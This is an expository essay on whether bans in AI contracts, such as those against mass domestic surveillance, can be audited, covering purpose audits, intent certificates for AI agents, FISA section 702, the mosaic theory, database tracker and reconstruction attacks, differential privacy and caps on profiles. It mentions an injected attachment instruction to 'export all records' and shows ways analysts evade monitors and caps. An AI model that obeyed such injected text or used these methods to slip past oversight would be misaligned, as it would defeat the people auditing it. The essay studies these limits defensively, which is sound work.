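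Scoring a model on permitted flows as well as forbidden ones prevents it from doing well by refusing everything. On a test with 60 forbidden flows and 40 permitted ones, a model that always refuses would get 60% of the answers right but fail on every permitted flow.

High scores on both counts would show good judgement but wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. A model can correctly refuse to reveal a secret and then leak it through other answers, as in the experiments that extracted Social Security numbers. Even a perfect score would show only that the model agrees with whoever wrote the answer key about the norms, and for an unfamiliar flow, that person may have had no established norm to go by.

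## Bans that depend on purpose or intent

Many rules forbid an act only when someone does it for a particular reason. A hospital employee may read a patient's record to treat the patient but not to gossip. Nearly all the HIPAA clauses that DeYoung and colleagues encoded depend on a purpose or belief. OpenAI's clause against domestic surveillance also applies only when the surveillance is intentional.

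### Identical records

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent for the addresses and daily routines of 500 people who live around a city square. The analyst might be planning an evacuation because a river is rising, or might want to watch a protest movement the residents have started. The office forbids using the agent to watch protest movements, but the agent runs the same queries in both cases, so the logs are identical.

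A check that reads only the log is a function C from logs to verdicts. With ℓ₁ for the evacuation log and ℓ₂ for the protest log,

if ℓ₁ = ℓ₂, then C(ℓ₁) = C(ℓ₂).

But the rule permits the evacuation queries and forbids the protest queries. C is therefore unsound if it passes the log and incomplete if it rejects it. The same is true of any check of this log, including one by a language model or a human expert. Comparing several runs, which exposed the biased screening program, doesn't help because the agent behaves identically in both versions and only the analyst's plans differ.

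The argument covers only situations that leave the same record, so checking a purpose may still be possible when the logs differ. An evacuation planner might next ask for bus capacities and a list of residents who use wheelchairs, while someone watching the protesters might ask who posted about the last march. An investigator who reads the analyst's emails also has evidence from outside the log. But a new entry helps only if it is hard to fake. If the office adds a box for the reason, and the analyst watching the protesters types "evacuation", the logs match again.

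### Purpose as part of a plan

To audit a rule about purpose, an auditor needs a definition of acting for a purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, proposed that an act is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The act doesn't have to succeed, since a doctor who orders a test that finds nothing still ordered it to reach a diagnosis. It doesn't have to be necessary either, so if a scan and a specialist's opinion would do equally well, whichever the doctor chooses is for the diagnosis.

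They model planning as a Markov decision process. In each state s, the person chooses an action a, which earns a score r(s, a) for how well it serves the purpose and leads to each next state s′ with some probability t(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later scores count for less. A best plan always chooses an action that reaches the maximum in

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ t(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ],

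where the sum runs over all next states. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude plans with actions that the person could drop without loss.

In their example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays, and the hospital allows referrals only for treatment. The physician takes an X-ray, which is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the physician can send the record to the private practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12 and everything else scores 0. With γ set at 0.9, the options after the X-ray have these values for treatment:

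| X-ray | Don't send the record | Send the record first |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| unclear | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |

When the X-ray is clear, sending the record only delays the diagnosis, so no best plan for treatment includes it. An auditor who finds that referral in the log has shown a violation. When the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is best for the patient, but it also earns the practice money, so a physician who cared only about profit would have sent it too. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

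They also surveyed people online to find out whether the definition matches ordinary usage, and analysed 187 responses. Participants read about a case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist, under a rule that permits this only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had not obeyed it. The scenarios described the plans explicitly, which may have made people pay more attention to them than they otherwise would.

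### What an audit of purpose can prove

An only-for rule permits an act for listed purposes and no others, as in "only for treatment". A not-for rule forbids one purpose, as in "not for profit". In both cases, the auditor works out which behaviour could have produced the log, and whether any of it fits a best plan for the purpose that the rule names:

| Rule | No best plan fits the log | Some best plan fits the log |
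|---|---|---|
| only for treatment | violation | inconclusive |
| not for profit | compliance | inconclusive |

An audit can therefore prove that someone broke an only-for rule, but not that they followed it. For a not-for rule, it can prove compliance but not a violation. Among the inconclusive cases under a not-for rule, Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating those that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one.

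They considered it practically impossible to prove compliance with an only-for rule, because some forbidden purpose would usually lead to the same actions. They thought this mattered little, since the person is still "doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". This is reasonable for the physician, whose patient gets the same care either way. It is much less reassuring for the analyst, because a list of 500 people's routines can still be used to watch them after the flood, and the log may not record that use.

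The method also requires the auditor to model everything the person could have done and how well each option would have served the purpose. It assumes perfect planning, which Tschantz and colleagues admit holds people to "unrealistically high standards". A physician who sends a clear X-ray for a second opinion out of excessive caution would look like a violator. People often have several purposes at once, and in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), Tschantz, Datta and Wing found it difficult to say which purpose each action in a combined plan is for. Their *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013) extended the model from actions to the use of information.

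An organization can avoid some of these problems by using the model beforehand to write a simpler rule. Tschantz and colleagues simulated physicians who could spend time either reading a patient's record in a regional store or studying medical literature. If a typical patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to seek treatment, reading that patient's record counted as being for treatment only if it improved care about 9,700 times as much as studying did. Managers could conclude that physicians should read a record only if the patient is much more likely than average to seek care. They could require an appointment, for example, and a monitor can check for one without knowing the physician's purpose.

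### Declared purposes

Cryptographers also replace a purpose with a list of permitted operations. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*, ask what it would take for a key or payment credential to work only for a given purpose P. They distinguish the operations the mechanism permits, A(P), from those its issuer declares as the intended use, I(P). The mechanism is sound and complete when the two sets are equal.

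Mittal and Thakkar give the example of a token that lets an assistant pay one invoice of up to $50 to one merchant during one week. The assistant can pass on a narrower token, say for $20, but nobody can widen it again. Anyone who spends the token twice reveals the account that withdrew it. They proved these properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. However, the same $50 payment to the same merchant could settle the invoice or be a bribe. They treat the match between I(P) and the human purpose as an assumption that cannot be proved.

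Other systems attach permitted purposes to the data. *A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (Montas, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2026) describes PurPL, a programming language in which each piece of data has a list of purposes and each function specifies which purpose its inputs must have. If a patient agrees to share their obesity status with a research trial, but a programmer mistakenly passes the trial the patient's record of sexually transmitted diseases, the checker rejects the program before it runs. The checker also tracks consent that patients withdraw and purposes that an organization suspends. But it doesn't verify that a function uses data for the purpose it names. A function labelled "survey" could use an email address for something else, as long as it didn't pass the address to a function that required a different purpose.

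Meta's Policy Zones system uses purpose labels to check tens of millions of data flows a day in the company's data warehouse, according to Meta (2025). An engineer might label a table of message delivery times as messaging data, and a central file lists the purposes for which jobs may use data with that label, such as training a spam filter. The system compares each job's declared purpose with the list and blocks the job if that purpose is forbidden. Anything the job produces must normally have the same label, so the system also blocks a job that writes the data to an unlabelled table.

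The guarantee covers only flows that the system can track and data that someone has labelled correctly. Meta (2024) describes finding the relevant data through manual inspection and machine-learning classifiers, and starting new rules in a mode that logs violations without blocking them. Engineers can override the labels that the system infers for a training job. Approved exceptions, some of which require human expert review, can remove a label from derived data. Some code outside the main query language is too opaque to track, so Meta keeps the data that this code processes separate. Comparing a declared purpose with a list also does not establish that the declaration is true.

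A declaration of purpose is useful even when it is false. An analyst who has to write "evacuation" before getting the 500 routines has made a specific, timestamped statement under their own name. If the list later turns up in a file on the protest movement, the office can discipline the analyst for lying without having to infer their intent from the queries.

### Certificates of intent

A related problem is that an AI agent may do something its user never intended. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose turning each user request into a short-lived certificate that lists who made the request, which kinds of action it covers, which data those actions may touch and when the permission expires. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate covers reading and summarizing. The system then hides the export tool from the agent and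 rejects any call to it. An instruction in an attachment to "export all records" can't add anything to the certificate, because the certificate is based only on the user's own message.

In Zhu and Wang's system, no certificate, accurate or not, can give an agent more access than the organization's fixed permissions allow, provided every tool call passes through the system. Keeping the agent within the user's request also requires an accurate certificate and correct descriptions of what the tools do. A language model may write the certificate and get it wrong.

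In tests with real models, the system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted drafts that went beyond the request in 9% to 27% of the tasks involving attacks or mismatched actions. A draft has no effect until someone approves it, so a reviewer would still decide whether to act on these drafts. Stricter certificates would have prevented these errors, but the system would have completed substantially less work. Zhu and Wang wrote the tasks and the correct answers, so the rates may differ in real use.

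Zhu and Wang write that a certificate is not "proof of the user's latent mental intent". The analyst's request for 500 routines would produce the same certificate whether it was for the evacuation or the protest. Certificates can therefore stop an agent from turning a narrow request into surveillance, but not a user who asks for surveillance by describing it as something else.

### "Intentionally" and incidental collection

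OpenAI's added terms cover only intentional or deliberate surveillance. The US government has long applied a similar limit under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) puts the number of foreigners at hundreds of thousands a year.

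The statute forbids agencies to intentionally target anyone they know to be in the United States, or to target a foreigner in order to reach a particular person there. When a targeted foreigner corresponds with an American, the agency also gets the American's side of the correspondence, which the government calls incidental collection. The record of the collection would look the same whether the agency wanted the foreigner's messages or the American's.

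The limit on intent also applies mainly when messages are collected. Laperruque (2026) writes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that agencies have deliberately searched the collected messages for those of Americans, and that the government doesn't count such searches as surveillance.

Section 702 was due to expire on 12 June 2026 after attempts at a temporary extension failed, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Collection could continue after that date until the court's yearly authorization ran out. It is unclear whether Congress has since renewed the law. OpenAI's added terms exclude agencies such as the NSA, which runs much of this collection, so section 702 matters here mainly as a precedent.

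Critics expect the Department to read the new clause the same way. EFF, a digital-rights organization, argues that the word "intentionally" does little to restrain a government that has long described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were Americans, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

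There is also a good case that the clause adds protection. It explicitly covers purchased data, so an official who deliberately used such data to track Americans would violate it even if the purchase was legal. Laperruque is encouraged that the terms mention the use of data as well as its procurement, and calls the exclusion of intelligence agencies meaningful. The clause also needs some allowance for accidents, because without one the Department might break the contract whenever the system summarized a foreigner's email that mentioned an American.

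Intent may also be easier to prove with a language model than with a wiretap, because users often state what they want. A request to "find out which of these Americans attended the march" differs in the log from a request for flood planning. Courts can also infer intent from orders, emails and patterns of behaviour, without the certainty of a formal proof. Such evidence is most useful against careless or open violations, because an official who knows the clause can word requests neutrally and keep the reasons out of writing.

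The clause's scope depends on whether "intentionally" covers results that someone foresees but doesn't seek. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law, distinguishes acting "purposely" from acting "knowingly", which includes being practically certain of a result. A court interpreting a contract need not follow that distinction. But if the clause covers foreseen results, buying the prayer-app data could violate it, because the buyer could be practically certain that some users were American. A contract that said "knowingly" would cover foreseen results more clearly. It would also be easier to audit, since the Department could be required to record an estimate of the number of Americans in a dataset before buying it.

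The clause is also a not-for rule, so an audit based on best plans could sometimes clear the Department but never prove a violation. Under an only-for rule, the audit could sometimes prove a violation but never clear the Department. Suppose the contract allowed the system to process bulk location data only to find foreign targets, and the broker had marked which phones were American. If those phones were no help in finding the targets, loading their records would add nothing to any plan for the permitted purpose, and an auditor could call it a violation. The Department might reply that the American phones could lead it to foreign contacts, and the auditor would then need a model of how useful the phones were for finding targets.

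## Bans that depend on scale and accumulation

Anthropic and OpenAI both ruled out *mass* domestic surveillance, which implies that looking up one person may be acceptable when looking up a million is not. Suppose the office with the phone-location table allows any single lookup but bans mass tracking. A check that judges each query alone has to treat the 50,000th lookup like the first, because the queries themselves don't differ. As with the identical evacuation and protest logs, such a check can't be both sound and complete. The checker needs a record of the office's previous lookups.

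A ban on mass surveillance also needs a threshold on the right quantity. The word "mass" suggests large numbers of people, but Amodei's worry about assembling scattered records into a picture of someone's life applies even to one person. A cap on the number of queries would not prevent mass surveillance, because a single query can cover a whole population. Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Spying* (2025) that human labour used to limit mass spying, because someone had to listen to the recordings and sort them. AI can summarize and sort millions of conversations, so an agency could ask in one request for everyone planning to attend a protest.

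### Profiles from harmless records

Labels don't help much with accumulation, because public data joined to other public data is still labeled public. An office could restrict particular combinations, such as any file that contains both movements and web browsing. But 40 kinds of record can be combined in more than a trillion ways, too many for anyone to review.

Information theory gives a way to measure how fast harmless facts add up. Learning a fact that is true of a fraction p of the population provides log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer that splits the population in half provides one bit. Singling out one person among 340 million, roughly the population of the United States, takes log₂(340,000,000), or about 28.3 bits. The isolated model in FIDES, which may answer only yes or no, could therefore identify an American in 29 well-chosen answers.

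Ordinary facts provide many bits at once. The figures below assume that birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years and that the three facts are independent:

| Fact | Share of the population | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| date of birth | 1 in 29,200 | 14.8 |
| home district of 10,000 people | 1 in 34,000 | 15.1 |
| all three | 1 in 2 billion | 30.9 |

On these assumptions, most Americans would be the only person in the country to match all three. Real facts overlap, since knowing where someone lives helps predict where they work, but locations are still very distinctive. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points from phone-tower records were enough to single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million.

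A drafter could set a limit in bits, but would also have to consider how much uncertainty is left. Under the rule that lets a stranger test nine passwords, a final guess made after the tests is ten times as likely to be right as one made before them. That is a leak of log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, however many passwords exist. But the final guess succeeds once in 100 billion tries if there are a trillion possible passwords, and half the time if there are 20.

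Combined records can also reveal facts that none of them contains. Nissenbaum describes such inferences as steps up a "data food chain". In one example, a medical insurer acquires a fitness-tracking company's data on weight, exercise and diet and uses it to predict who has a heart condition. Companies tend to assume that the loose rules for fitness data also cover the prediction. Nissenbaum argues that the inferred fact has to be judged by its own norms, and that tighter rules on harmless data may be justified by what people can infer from it.

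She compares this to fertilizer bombs. Fertilizer is harmless on a farm, but in 2011 the US government proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate to register. A surveillance ban could likewise set a threshold and restrict lookups only above it.

### The mosaic theory

American courts have struggled with such thresholds for over a decade. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and judges traditionally considered each step of an investigation separately to decide whether it was a search. Under the "mosaic theory", many steps that are not searches individually can together amount to one. A federal appeals court adopted the theory in 2010, in a case where police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The court reasoned that a woman's trip to a gynaecologist reveals little by itself, but more when she visits a baby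 shop a few weeks later.

When that case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device, but five justices wrote or joined opinions that leaned towards the mosaic theory. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court recognized that people have an expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements" and held that obtaining seven days of phone-tower records was a search. It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

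Orin Kerr, a law professor, had warned that the theory would leave courts with many new and difficult questions to answer, including how to count. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, asks questions like these:

- If a GPS device records for one hour a day over 28 days, is that 28 days of monitoring or 28 hours?
- If police track someone for five days, give up, and track the same person for three days a few years later, do the days add up to eight?
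- Do six days of GPS tracking, three days of phone-tower records and one day of watching the suspect make ten days or six?
- If state and federal investigators each track a suspect for five days, has anyone exceeded a limit of seven?

The justices raised similar questions in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to get phone locations from Google, and the government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed, writing that it had never understood Fourth Amendment protection as starting only once an intrusion "goes too far". It asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

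Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the Chatrie decision may in practice end the mosaic theory. That seems right for phone locations that police demand from a company, since even a small amount is now protected. It also fits the advice in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a law review note, that courts should draw lines by the type of information instead of the length of surveillance. But Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision narrow, and the case did not involve data bought from a broker, so a contract covering purchased data may still need its own limit on quantity.

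Kerr's questions are also much less of a problem for a contract than for a constitution, because the parties can agree in writing, before counting starts, that an hour of recording counts as a day or that days expire after a year. But they still need a reason to choose one number over another.

### Looking for the threshold in data

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, thought that machine learning could supply that reason. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, Bellovin (2014) defends a paper he wrote with three colleagues from computer science and law. The four pointed to experiments in which programs had predicted people's ethnicity, or whether they had a partner, from location data alone. They proposed plotting the accuracy of such predictions against the length of monitoring. They would say that a mosaic has formed where the curve bends sharply upwards, which is where each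 extra day starts to reveal more than the one before.

They drew a tentative line at about one week because people's movements repeat weekly, so someone's location today is a good predictor of their location in exactly seven days. Another study had put the potential predictability of people's movements at 93%. Bellovin called the line "not firm" and wanted experiments on questions that matter in law.

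The evidence for a one-week threshold is weak, because knowing someone's routine is different from knowing their religion or health. In a study that the team used to illustrate the method, accuracy in predicting ethnicity jumped after about five weeks and again after about 27, while accuracy in predicting whether someone was born in America climbed at around 20 days. The thresholds depend on what is being predicted, the algorithm and its training data, so the team recommended rechecking them every few years. A threshold based on 2014 models would probably allow too much data now.

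A limit on duration can protect people's habits but not their single visits, which can be discovered without accumulating data. The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that two hours of location data can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic.

### Secrets from totals

Statisticians met the problem of accumulation earlier, when publishing totals from databases of confidential individual records. Suppose a company with 100 staff will disclose the total pay of any group but nobody's salary. An analyst asks for the total for all 100, which is 5,090,000, and then for everyone except the director, which is 5,000,000. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the director's salary, 90,000.

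An obvious defence is to refuse any total that covers fewer than ten people or leaves out fewer than ten. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), showed that this almost never works. The analyst picks some middle-sized group, called a tracker, and asks four permitted questions. Here the tracker is everyone who works on the ground floor:

| Group | People | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
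| ground floor | 50 | 2,600,000 |
| not ground floor | 50 | 2,490,000 |
| director, or ground floor | 50 | 2,600,000 |
| director, or not ground floor | 51 | 2,580,000 |

The top two totals cover everyone once and add up to 5,090,000. The bottom two cover the director twice and everyone else once, and add up to 5,180,000. The difference, 90,000, is the director's salary, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing which floor the director works on.

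Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, concluded that information-flow controls were the wrong tools for stopping such attacks, because the controls have "no notion of a history of information already given out".

The company could keep that history and have an auditor refuse any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose someone. This is feasible for total pay, because each answer is a linear equation and standard algebra shows whether the equations together determine anyone's salary. Yes-or-no facts are harder. If a count shows that three people in a group of three have a criminal record, then each of them has one, but the same algebra would miss this because x + y + z = 3 has many other solutions when x, y and z can be any numbers. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2000 that deciding whether a list of such counts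 exposes anyone is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

Refusals can leak information too. Suppose an analyst knows that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Cy is 90,000, and asks for the highest between Ann and Bob. If that is also 90,000, the auditor can answer safely. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that Cy earns 90,000, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor refuses only in that case, so the analyst can infer Cy's salary from the refusal. To prevent this, the auditor can decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer, and refuse whenever any possible answer would expose someone, but it will then refuse many harmless questions.

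### Reconstruction from approximate answers

Instead of refusing, the company could give slightly wrong answers. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors do not protect the data if the analyst can ask many questions.

Let each of n people have a secret bit, 0 or 1, such as whether they have a criminal record. The analyst can ask how many people in any group have a 1, and every answer is within E of the truth. After asking about every possible group, the analyst looks for any list of n bits that is within E of all the answers. The true list qualifies, so at least one exists. Whichever list the analyst finds must be nearly right:

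1. Consider the group of people whose true bit is 0. The true count is 0, so the answer was at most E.
2. The analyst's list is within E of that answer, so it has at most 2E ones in this group, and each of those is a mistake.
3. By the same reasoning, the list has at most 2E mistakes among people whose true bit is 1.

The list is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the analyst gets at least 96% of the secrets right.

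Nobody could ask about every possible group in a database of 10,000 people, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also gave a fast attack that needs only about n(log n)² randomly chosen groups. It recovers almost all the bits if the errors are much smaller than √n. A database that answers that many questions must therefore add errors of around √n or reveal almost all the bits.

### Differential privacy

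Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, turned this trade-off into a precise rule. A program M that answers questions about a database has a privacy loss of at most ε if

Pr( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( M(D′) is in S )

for every set S of possible answers and every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. With ε = 0, the rule would forbid one person's record from having any influence, much like the border agency's rule on religion. A small positive ε allows a little influence and limits how much anyone can learn from it.

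The main advantage here is that privacy losses add up in a known way. Under the basic composition theorem, 100 answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 10. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular person is in a database of protesters. One answer multiplies the odds by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the chance stays near 0.1%. A hundred answers could multiply the odds by as much as e^10, or about 22,000, which would raise the chance to about 96%, so the guarantee would provide almost no protection.

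This is a worst case. A sharper theorem lowers the total to about 6.3 if the parties accept a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails, but the odds could still rise by a factor of about 550.

Limiting the loss makes answers less accurate. The standard method adds random noise to each count, with an average size of 1/ε. At a loss of 0.1, a count is off by about 10 on average. If the database has to answer 100 questions with a total loss of 1, each question gets only 0.01 and the average error is about 100. That hardly matters for a count of half a million people in a city, but it makes a count for a village of 80 useless. Salary totals need even more noise, because one salary can change a total by a lot. If salaries can be as high as 200,000, the noise at a loss of 0.1 averages 2 million, while the company's whole payroll is about 5 million. The database must also stop answering once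 the total loss reaches its limit.

Unlike most protections, differential privacy holds no matter what other data the observer has. Although it suits statistics, it doesn't suit looking up individuals. When the office asks where one phone is, the answer depends entirely on one person's record, so enough noise to protect that person would make the answer useless. Differential privacy also permits the kind of inference Nissenbaum worries about, in which a pattern learned from many people reveals something about someone who was never in the data.

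A surveillance ban can still use the same accounting method. The parties agree on a total in advance, the system subtracts each use from it, and use stops when the total reaches zero.

### A cap on people

The simplest total to keep is the number of different people the system has profiled. Let profile(p) be the event in which the system returns records about person p to a user or a model. A cap of 1,000 people in any 30 days is

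□ ( #{ p : ◆≤30d profile(p) } ≤ 1,000 ).

Here # means "the number of", and the part in braces is the set of people profiled in the last 30 days. A query that returns records on 500 people counts as 500 profile events.

A trace normally covers one run, and every run might stay well below the cap. The office therefore has to merge the logs of all its runs into one trace, ordered by time. The cap is an ordinary safety property of that trace, because once the count reaches 1,001, nothing later can undo the violation.

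A halting monitor can also enforce it. Only a new profile can push the count over the cap, and the monitor can block profiles. It can't block the passage of time, but time only lowers the count, as old profiles expire. The monitor needs just a list of people with the date of each one's latest profile. With a cap of three people, it would give these verdicts:

| Date | Request | People in the last 30 days, with this one | Verdict |
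|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Ann | Ann | permit |
| 5 March | Bob | Ann, Bob | permit |
| 9 March | Ann | Ann, Bob | permit |
| 12 March | Cy | Ann, Bob, Cy | permit |
| 20 March | Dee | Ann, Bob, Cy, Dee | block |
| 5 April | Dee | Ann, Cy, Dee | permit |

Bob's profile has expired by 5 April, but Ann's has not, because the office looked her up again on 9 March. The moving window also resolves the Supreme Court's question about when the clock resets. A cap per calendar month would instead let the office profile 1,000 people on 31 January and another 1,000 the next day.

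This formula still allows about 12,000 people a year, so a drafter might add a yearly cap. It also puts no limit on how much the office learns about each person. For that, let lookup(p, t) be a lookup of record type t, such as movements or purchases, about person p:

for every person p: □ ( #{ t : ◆≤30d lookup(p, t) } ≤ 3 ).

Under this rule, the office may combine at most three types of record about any one person in 30 days. A supervisor could lift the limit for a named suspect.

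### Pooling the counts

A cap is easy to evade if each account or supplier keeps its own count. If 50 analysts each have an account with a cap of 1,000 people, their office can profile 50,000. Similarly, the US military has agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and if each company separately enforced a cap of 1,000, the military could profile 3,000 people.

Solving this takes no new theory, but it does require one shared ledger that every account and supplier must update before releasing a profile. Banks already do something similar when several cards share one credit limit. The obstacles are practical and political, since agencies may refuse to tell a supplier, or each other, whom they are investigating. The ledger would also list everyone the government has looked up, which would make it a tempting target. It could hold coded identifiers instead of names, with an independent body keeping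 the key.

The ledger also has to match entries that refer to the same person. If it counts someone's phone number, number plate and name as three people, the check will block permitted lookups and so be incomplete. If it merges two people called John Smith, the check will allow lookups on one person too many and so be unsound. These errors can occur even though the formula is exact.

### Limits of counting

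A threshold of 1,000 people, like a minimum review time before a strike, works better as a limit than as a definition, because no mechanism can determine that mass surveillance begins at 1,001. People would still judge the cases below the limit. The drafters could base the number on the office's past caseload, which would be easier to defend than a guess about when surveillance violates privacy.

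They also have to decide what counts as a profile. In the *Chatrie* case, police first got anonymized locations for every phone within 150 metres of the bank, and Google eventually named three users. Counting only named users would give three profiles, even though police had received data on everyone nearby. The Court said that a short time limit does little when officials can pick the hours they want from a database that covers all of someone's movements. A cap on people has the same weakness. An agency that could search everyone's records and count only the results might use its 1,000 profiles on the organizers of a protest movement. Counting everyone whose records reach the model would prevent this, but it would also block searches for a lost child in a crowded station unless the contract made an exception.

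Counting people also doesn't show what the answers reveal together. The office could ask only for totals and use a tracker to extract individual records from them, and the log would contain no profile events. Detecting this in general requires auditing the queries, which is computationally hard. The practical alternative is to limit the number of totals or add noise to them, though the office then gets fewer useful answers.

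Data outside the system is the hardest limit to overcome, because a ledger can record only what passes through the systems connected to it. Extending the ledger to brokers would cover purchased data, but not files the office already had or searches it ran with its own software.

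## Bans whose words need interpretation

Anyone who writes a cap on profiles has to define "profile", and the definition will contain other words that people can dispute. Legal philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone tried to check a contract by computer.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly forbids cars, but competent speakers of English can disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought that general words usually have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. He later called this feature of rules "open texture".

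A longer definition changes which cases are unclear, but it doesn't eliminate the penumbra of unclear cases. If the park forbids anything with a motor and at least two wheels, bicycles are clearly allowed, but the rule now bans electric wheelchairs. Hart argued that drafters can't settle every case in advance because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they have never considered. For example, people who wanted a quiet park may never have weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

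Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose veterans mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, yet few people would say the rule forbids the memorial.

A formal specification decides doubtful cases in advance, including those its writers never thought of, whereas a term left to human judgment leaves such cases open until someone can look at them.

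### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, treated the choice between these approaches in 1992 as a matter of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court applies it. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule pays off when the same kind of decision comes up often. If the rule costs F more to write and saves c on each decision, it is cheaper once the number of decisions n satisfies

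n > F / c.

If lawyers spend 400 extra hours on a definition that saves half an hour per decision, it takes 800 decisions to recover that time. A busy AI system could handle that many queries in a minute.

This is a strong argument for rules wherever a monitor has to decide, but a weaker one for rare and varied decisions. An office might consider building a new database of faces once a year, and it can take a week to judge whether that counts as surveillance. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves room for this kind of case-by-case judgment. The US government has called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations, according to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

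### What "mass surveillance" covers

Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security law publication Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government but thought the company's surveillance ban unclear. In *The Situation* (10 March 2026), he pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. It might describe legal practices, such as using cameras outside the Pentagon to compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists, as well as plainly illegal ones, such as intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants.

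Wittes asked whether the ban covers only collecting data or also analysing it. A ban on analysis might stop the military from studying vaccination records, or from checking where Americans live in an area it is considering bombing. It was also unclear whether the ban covers open programmes as well as covert ones, and whether it covers satellite images, purchases or DNA as well as communications.

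Wittes considered borrowing a definition from existing law. A ban on unlawful surveillance would add no restriction, because the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" already excludes it. A ban on surveillance of communications without authorization from Congress would permit section 702 collection and prohibit surveillance under Executive Order 12333. But this ban would not cover a secret database of medical records, because the database contains no communications.

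The definition that Wittes proposed covers covert intelligence gathering, without a warrant or other legal process, that is intended to collect bulk data on a large number of Americans. It applies to any kind of data, whether or not the collection is legal. These are its likely verdicts on five uses:

| Use | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The AI breaks into a phone company and secretly copies millions of Americans' call records | yes |
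| A health agency openly uses the AI to follow an epidemic through clinic records | no: open, and not for intelligence, policing or defence |
| Cameras outside the Pentagon match visitors' faces | unclear: visible cameras, but for defence |
| The AI secretly buys a million Americans' movements from a broker | probably yes |
| An official secretly buys the same data and has the AI analyse it | apparently no: the AI only analyses |

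The last two uses differ only in who makes the purchase, and the final one is close to the case that worried Amodei. Wittes excludes analysis because he thinks Anthropic should aim to keep Claude from spying, not to regulate how the government handles data it lawfully has. But AI's main contribution to surveillance is analysis, since agencies could already buy the records. Limiting the ban to covert programmes would also protect most of the harmless research that concerned Wittes. Anthropic could therefore adopt that limit and still ban covert bulk analysis, perhaps with an exception for estimating harm to civilians.

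Even the meaning of "collect" is disputed. Astral Codex Ten says officials use "collecting" to mean searching a database and use other words for adding data to it. A director of national intelligence answered "no" under oath when asked whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. If the parties used "collect" in the officials' sense, Wittes's definition would cover searches and exempt gathering data, the opposite of what Wittes intended.

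### Tracking, monitoring and identifiable information

OpenAI's added clause covers analysis more clearly because it mentions using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" for "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". The published wording does not define any of these terms.

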